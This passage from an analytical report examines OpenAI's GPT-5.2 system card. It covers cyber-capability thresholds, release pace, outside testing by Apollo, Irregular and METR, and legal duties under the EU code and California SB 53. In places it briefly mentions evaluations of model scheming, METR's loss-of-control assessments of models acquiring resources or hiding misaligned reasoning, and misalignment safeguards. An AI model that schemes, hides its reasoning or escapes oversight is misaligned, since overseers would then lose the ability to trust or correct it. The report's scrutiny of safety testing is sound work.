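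If OpenAI meant the response to apply only to cybersecurity, it had no reason to write "any of the Tracked Categories". The framework seems ambiguous here, and OpenAI could have clarified it with a sentence in the card. OpenAI may have written a Safeguards Report without saying so, since these reports are internal. Apollo's findings would have been useful evidence for such a report, because the framework accepts minimal signs of scheming as part of the case that a model is safe.

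### How the cybersecurity finding aged

In November's card for Codex-Max, OpenAI predicted that its models would cross the High threshold for cybersecurity "in the near future". It repeated the prediction in the GPT-5.2-Codex addendum. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership had decided that the Codex model was still not consistent enough to count as High.

On 5 February 2026, 56 days after launching GPT-5.2, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with High cyber safeguards. Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's formal position was more cautious. It had no definitive evidence that the model had High capability, but could no longer rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three cyber tests. On 5 March, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose model to receive the same treatment.

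OpenAI's tests show a real difference between these models and GPT-5.2. On the 11 range scenarios that all three attempted, GPT-5.2 Thinking passed 7, while GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking each passed 10. (The GPT-5.4 card lists a pass rate of only 47 percent for GPT-5.2, but that counts four scenarios that OpenAI never ran on it as failures.)

Irregular's *Model Evaluation* suggests a smaller difference. Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex, like GPT-5.2, mainly helped moderately skilled operators and supported experts on narrow tasks. It described the High label as conservative and reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had completed none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios. If Irregular is right, either GPT-5.2 was closer to the threshold than OpenAI's wording implied, or OpenAI was especially careful in February. The December conclusion that GPT-5.2 was below High was sound, but the wording "no plausible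 chance" was probably too confident.

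## Did competition affect the documentation?

The GPT-5.2 system card has gaps. For example, it doesn't cover the Pro version or state a judgment on safeguards. OpenAI may have run out of time in its race with Google. It may also have seen the model as a modest update that didn't need a more thorough card. If the race caused the gaps, OpenAI's cards from before December should have fewer of them.

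### Three views of OpenAI's pace

OpenAI's best defense is Simo's point that the company develops several models in parallel. Staff therefore had more than the 29 days between the releases of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to test the second model. Most of the safeguards also carried over from GPT-5, so a full new card would have repeated a lot of old text.

This defense is weaker if GPT-5.2 was more than a modest update. Its training data ends eleven months later than GPT-5.1's. In *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a student who found GPT-5.2 much worse at writing practice exams. Mowshowitz took such regressions as evidence that the two models weren't closely related. If so, OpenAI had less reason to rely on its earlier work.

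Mowshowitz nevertheless saw no sign of recklessness. He pointed out that one outside tester, Matt Shumer, had access from 25 November, 16 days before launch. He also noted that the reported staff dispute might have involved three employees out of 25. But the trend concerned him, because he found it hard to believe that each model would get proper safety attention if OpenAI released one every month.

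He seems to be the only named commentator who reviewed the card in any detail. He said the public reaction to the model was muted and blamed fatigue with new models. Frequent releases may therefore weaken outside scrutiny even if OpenAI's own work doesn't suffer.

Harsher critics say OpenAI has a record of rushing. Axios mentioned "a barrage of criticism" on this point without naming anyone. Known critics include Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI and said when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had taken a back seat to products. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety testing into about a week to launch before Google's Gemini. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

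This history makes a rush in December more believable, but none of it concerns GPT-5.2. The GPT-4.1 case mostly shows that OpenAI felt free to decide when a system card was needed.

### GPT-5.2's card and the earlier ones

The most useful comparison is with OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), which the company finished three weeks earlier for its programming model. The table shows the number of OpenAI's own tests in the three Tracked Categories.

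| Model | Date of card | Pages | Tests | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August, launch day | Far more than 26 | 13 | METR, SecureBio, Pattern Labs, Microsoft and others |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November, launch day | 4 | None reported | None named |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 18 November, the day before launch | 26 | 13 | METR, Irregular, Apollo |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December, launch day | 26 | 11 | Irregular, Apollo |

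OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1, the direct predecessor of GPT-5.2, was four pages long. It gave its conclusions on dangerous capabilities in one paragraph, based on "near-final" versions of the models, and included no scores. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI tested the final versions and published the scores. The GPT-5.1 card came out six days before Gemini 3, so the documentation became more thorough in these respects after Google's launch, the opposite of what one would expect if the launch had caused OpenAI to cut back.

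GPT-5.2's card looks worse next to Codex-Max's because OpenAI dropped two tests, SWE-Lancer, which consists of real freelance programming jobs, and a set of long questions about biological weapons. Codex-Max had refused every biology question, so that test was no longer informative unless OpenAI built a version of the model without refusals. OpenAI gave no reason for dropping SWE-Lancer.

The Codex-Max card also explains how the Safety Advisory Group reached its decision on cybersecurity. The group advised OpenAI's leaders to make the cyber tests harder, invest faster in safeguards, and ensure that outside testers could draw out a model's full abilities. GPT-5.2's card includes no comparable explanation or recommendations.

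OpenAI also reported less of Irregular's findings on GPT-5.2 than it had on Codex-Max. For Codex-Max, it broke the results down by difficulty and included Irregular's conclusion that the model would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. For GPT-5.2, it published only success rates and costs. The success rate on simulated network attacks was 37 percent for Codex-Max and 100 percent for GPT-5.2. OpenAI didn't say whether the two sets of challenges were comparable, so it's unclear whether the difference is as alarming as it looks. Mowshowitz wrote that Irregular's evaluation hadn't helped him figure things out.

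OpenAI also left out data on everyday safety. The GPT-5.1 card included early measurements from real ChatGPT traffic on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, though OpenAI warned that the error bars were wide. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI published traffic figures on deception but not on these three areas, which Simo named on launch day. This was probably the most useful information that OpenAI left out, because the hard-conversation tests have turned out to be a poor guide to real use.

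Page counts don't show what the cards cover. Codex-Max's and GPT-5.2's are both 26 pages, but Codex-Max's has several pages on the risks of a programming agent, such as writing malware or deleting a user's work, while GPT-5.2's covers factual errors and health advice. GPT-5's card had to explain safeguards that later cards could cite, and OpenAI has since added a section to it.

Comparing companies by the length of their documentation is even less informative. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November, is well over 100 pages long and covers biological and other weapons, cybersecurity, autonomy and the model's alignment. Google published a short model card for Gemini 3 Pro and put its tests for severe risks in a separate report, which also covered harmful manipulation. Google named the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo among its outside testers. These differences probably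 have more to do with each company's habits than with how much time it had.

### Possible signs of haste

Three passages in GPT-5.2's card look rushed. The first is about CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can break into web applications. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because of "infrastructure porting challenges". But the same sentence appears in the Codex-Max card, dated 18 November, so neither the code red nor Gemini 3's release that same day can have caused the problem. At most, the passage shows that OpenAI didn't fix the problem in the three weeks between the two cards.

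OpenAI also left a drop in Instant's resistance to jailbreaks for later investigation. Releasing models with known regressions may be a bad habit, but it was normal for OpenAI well before December. In August, the company reported that GPT-5's fast model had become worse at putting the system's instructions ahead of the user's, and promised a fix after launch. In November, it released GPT-5.1 Thinking despite small declines on forbidden content, and said it was working on them.

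Only the third item has no counterpart in the November cards. When GPT-5.2 scored poorly on self-harm prompts that included images, OpenAI staff manually reviewed the failures and found that the automated grader had marked some acceptable answers as unsafe. They concluded that the model met the company's launch requirements, which the card doesn't define, and postponed fixing the grader.

A month earlier, GPT-5.1 Thinking had scored 0.936 on the same test, down from 0.976 for GPT-5, and OpenAI had treated this as a real regression. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.941. Grader errors may have partly caused the November drop too, in which case OpenAI looked more carefully the second time. Putting off the grader's repair is weak evidence of haste, especially since staff took the time to check the answers themselves.

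The evidence of time pressure is much better for Codex-Max. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do without supervision, got its first version of that model on 4 November 2025. According to METR, OpenAI supplied another version on the 7th and confirmed on the 11th that it was final. On the 12th, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected this version and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on the 14th. OpenAI also acknowledged that another firm, Irregular, hadn't had time to experiment much with the model's ability to work past its memory limit.

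All this happened before Gemini 3 came out, which suggests that the code red changed little. OpenAI was already testing models on tight schedules and leaving some repairs until after launch. Competition may still have played a part, because OpenAI was already worried about Google in October.

### When METR tested GPT-5.2

METR's absence is the largest difference between the outside testing of GPT-5.2 and that of Codex-Max. For Codex-Max, METR had assessed whether OpenAI's models might soon speed up AI research more than tenfold or survive on their own by acquiring money and computers. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluation reports, none of which covers GPT-5.2.

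METR did measure GPT-5.2's time horizon, which is the length of task, judged by how long a human expert needs, that a model can complete half the time. METR added the model to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on 4 February 2026, 55 days after launch. *2026-02-05 Daily Ai News* (Dan, 2026) reported a first estimate of 6.6 hours, with a range of 3 hours 20 minutes to 17.5 hours. METR corrected an error in its measurements a month later, so that figure may have changed.

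Neither organization seems to have said whether METR had access before launch. It probably didn't, or at least not for long enough to finish its measurement. METR says these measurements usually take at least one to two weeks, and that it publishes once a model is public and it trusts the result. It had early access to GPT-5 and Codex-Max, and added GPT-5 the day before launch and Codex-Max on launch day. The delay for GPT-5.2 looks more like the one for Gemini 3 Pro, which METR added 77 days after release. But METR also has limited staff and was moving to a larger set of tasks that winter, so the delay alone doesn't show whether it had early access.

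OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not seeking a second report so soon. In November, METR had also looked ahead six months. It projected that the time horizon of OpenAI's models would reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 at worst, and set 20 hours as a cautious upper limit. It judged that models below that limit posed little risk of the kinds it studied. GPT-5.2's central estimate was well within the projection, and even the top of its range was below 20 hours. (The tasks had changed in between, so the comparison is approximate.)

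But the forecast assumed no major breakthrough, and METR hadn't verified the assurances about Codex-Max that it relied on. For example, OpenAI said it hadn't trained the model in a way that would push it to hide misaligned reasoning. A new model would have needed new assurances. If OpenAI was relying on the November forecast, it could have said so in the card.

Later events give some support to Mowshowitz's concern. METR's next report on an OpenAI model, published on 26 June 2026, covered GPT-5.6 Sol. In the meantime OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. METR published no full report on any of the four, though it may have chosen to spend its time elsewhere.

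### What OpenAI was obliged to do

OpenAI's framework has one formal provision for lowering safeguards in response to a rival's release. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable protections, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements in that category. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve less when people can get the same help from another.

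To relax its own safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

OpenAI did not invoke this clause for GPT-5.2, and there is no sign that Gemini 3 led it to lower its safeguards. But the clause covers only safeguards, so OpenAI could shorten its testing or write a less detailed system card in response to a competitor without invoking it.

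In December 2025, no American law required OpenAI to publish a system card. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August, and OpenAI had signed the code of practice that explains how to meet them. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with AI help and spot-checked, at least 20 business days is appropriate under the code for most evaluations of the most serious risks.

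To allow 20 business days before the 11 December launch, OpenAI would have had to give testers access by about 13 November, the day after GPT-5.1 came out. A company that develops models in parallel could do that. OpenAI gave no dates for Irregular's or Apollo's access, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

Short tests were common in any case, and not only at OpenAI. miclchen found that METR got GPT-5 four weeks before launch but had only about two weeks with Codex-Max. The UK AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5. Some of these testers may have needed less time than the code's figure, which isn't a fixed minimum. The European Commission's powers to enforce the duties underlying the code were not due to begin until August 2026.

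California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, 21 days after GPT-5.2's release. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their catastrophic risk assessment and the role of outside evaluators. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

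GPT-5.2's card would probably have met most of the reporting requirements, since it covers the main risks and names two outside evaluators. The bigger change was that a company could now break the law by violating its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misalignment that its framework requires for models with High cyber capability. OpenAI denied this and argued that those protections apply only if a model can also act autonomously over long periods. This part of the framework had already been unclear when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, but now the ambiguity could lead to a fine.
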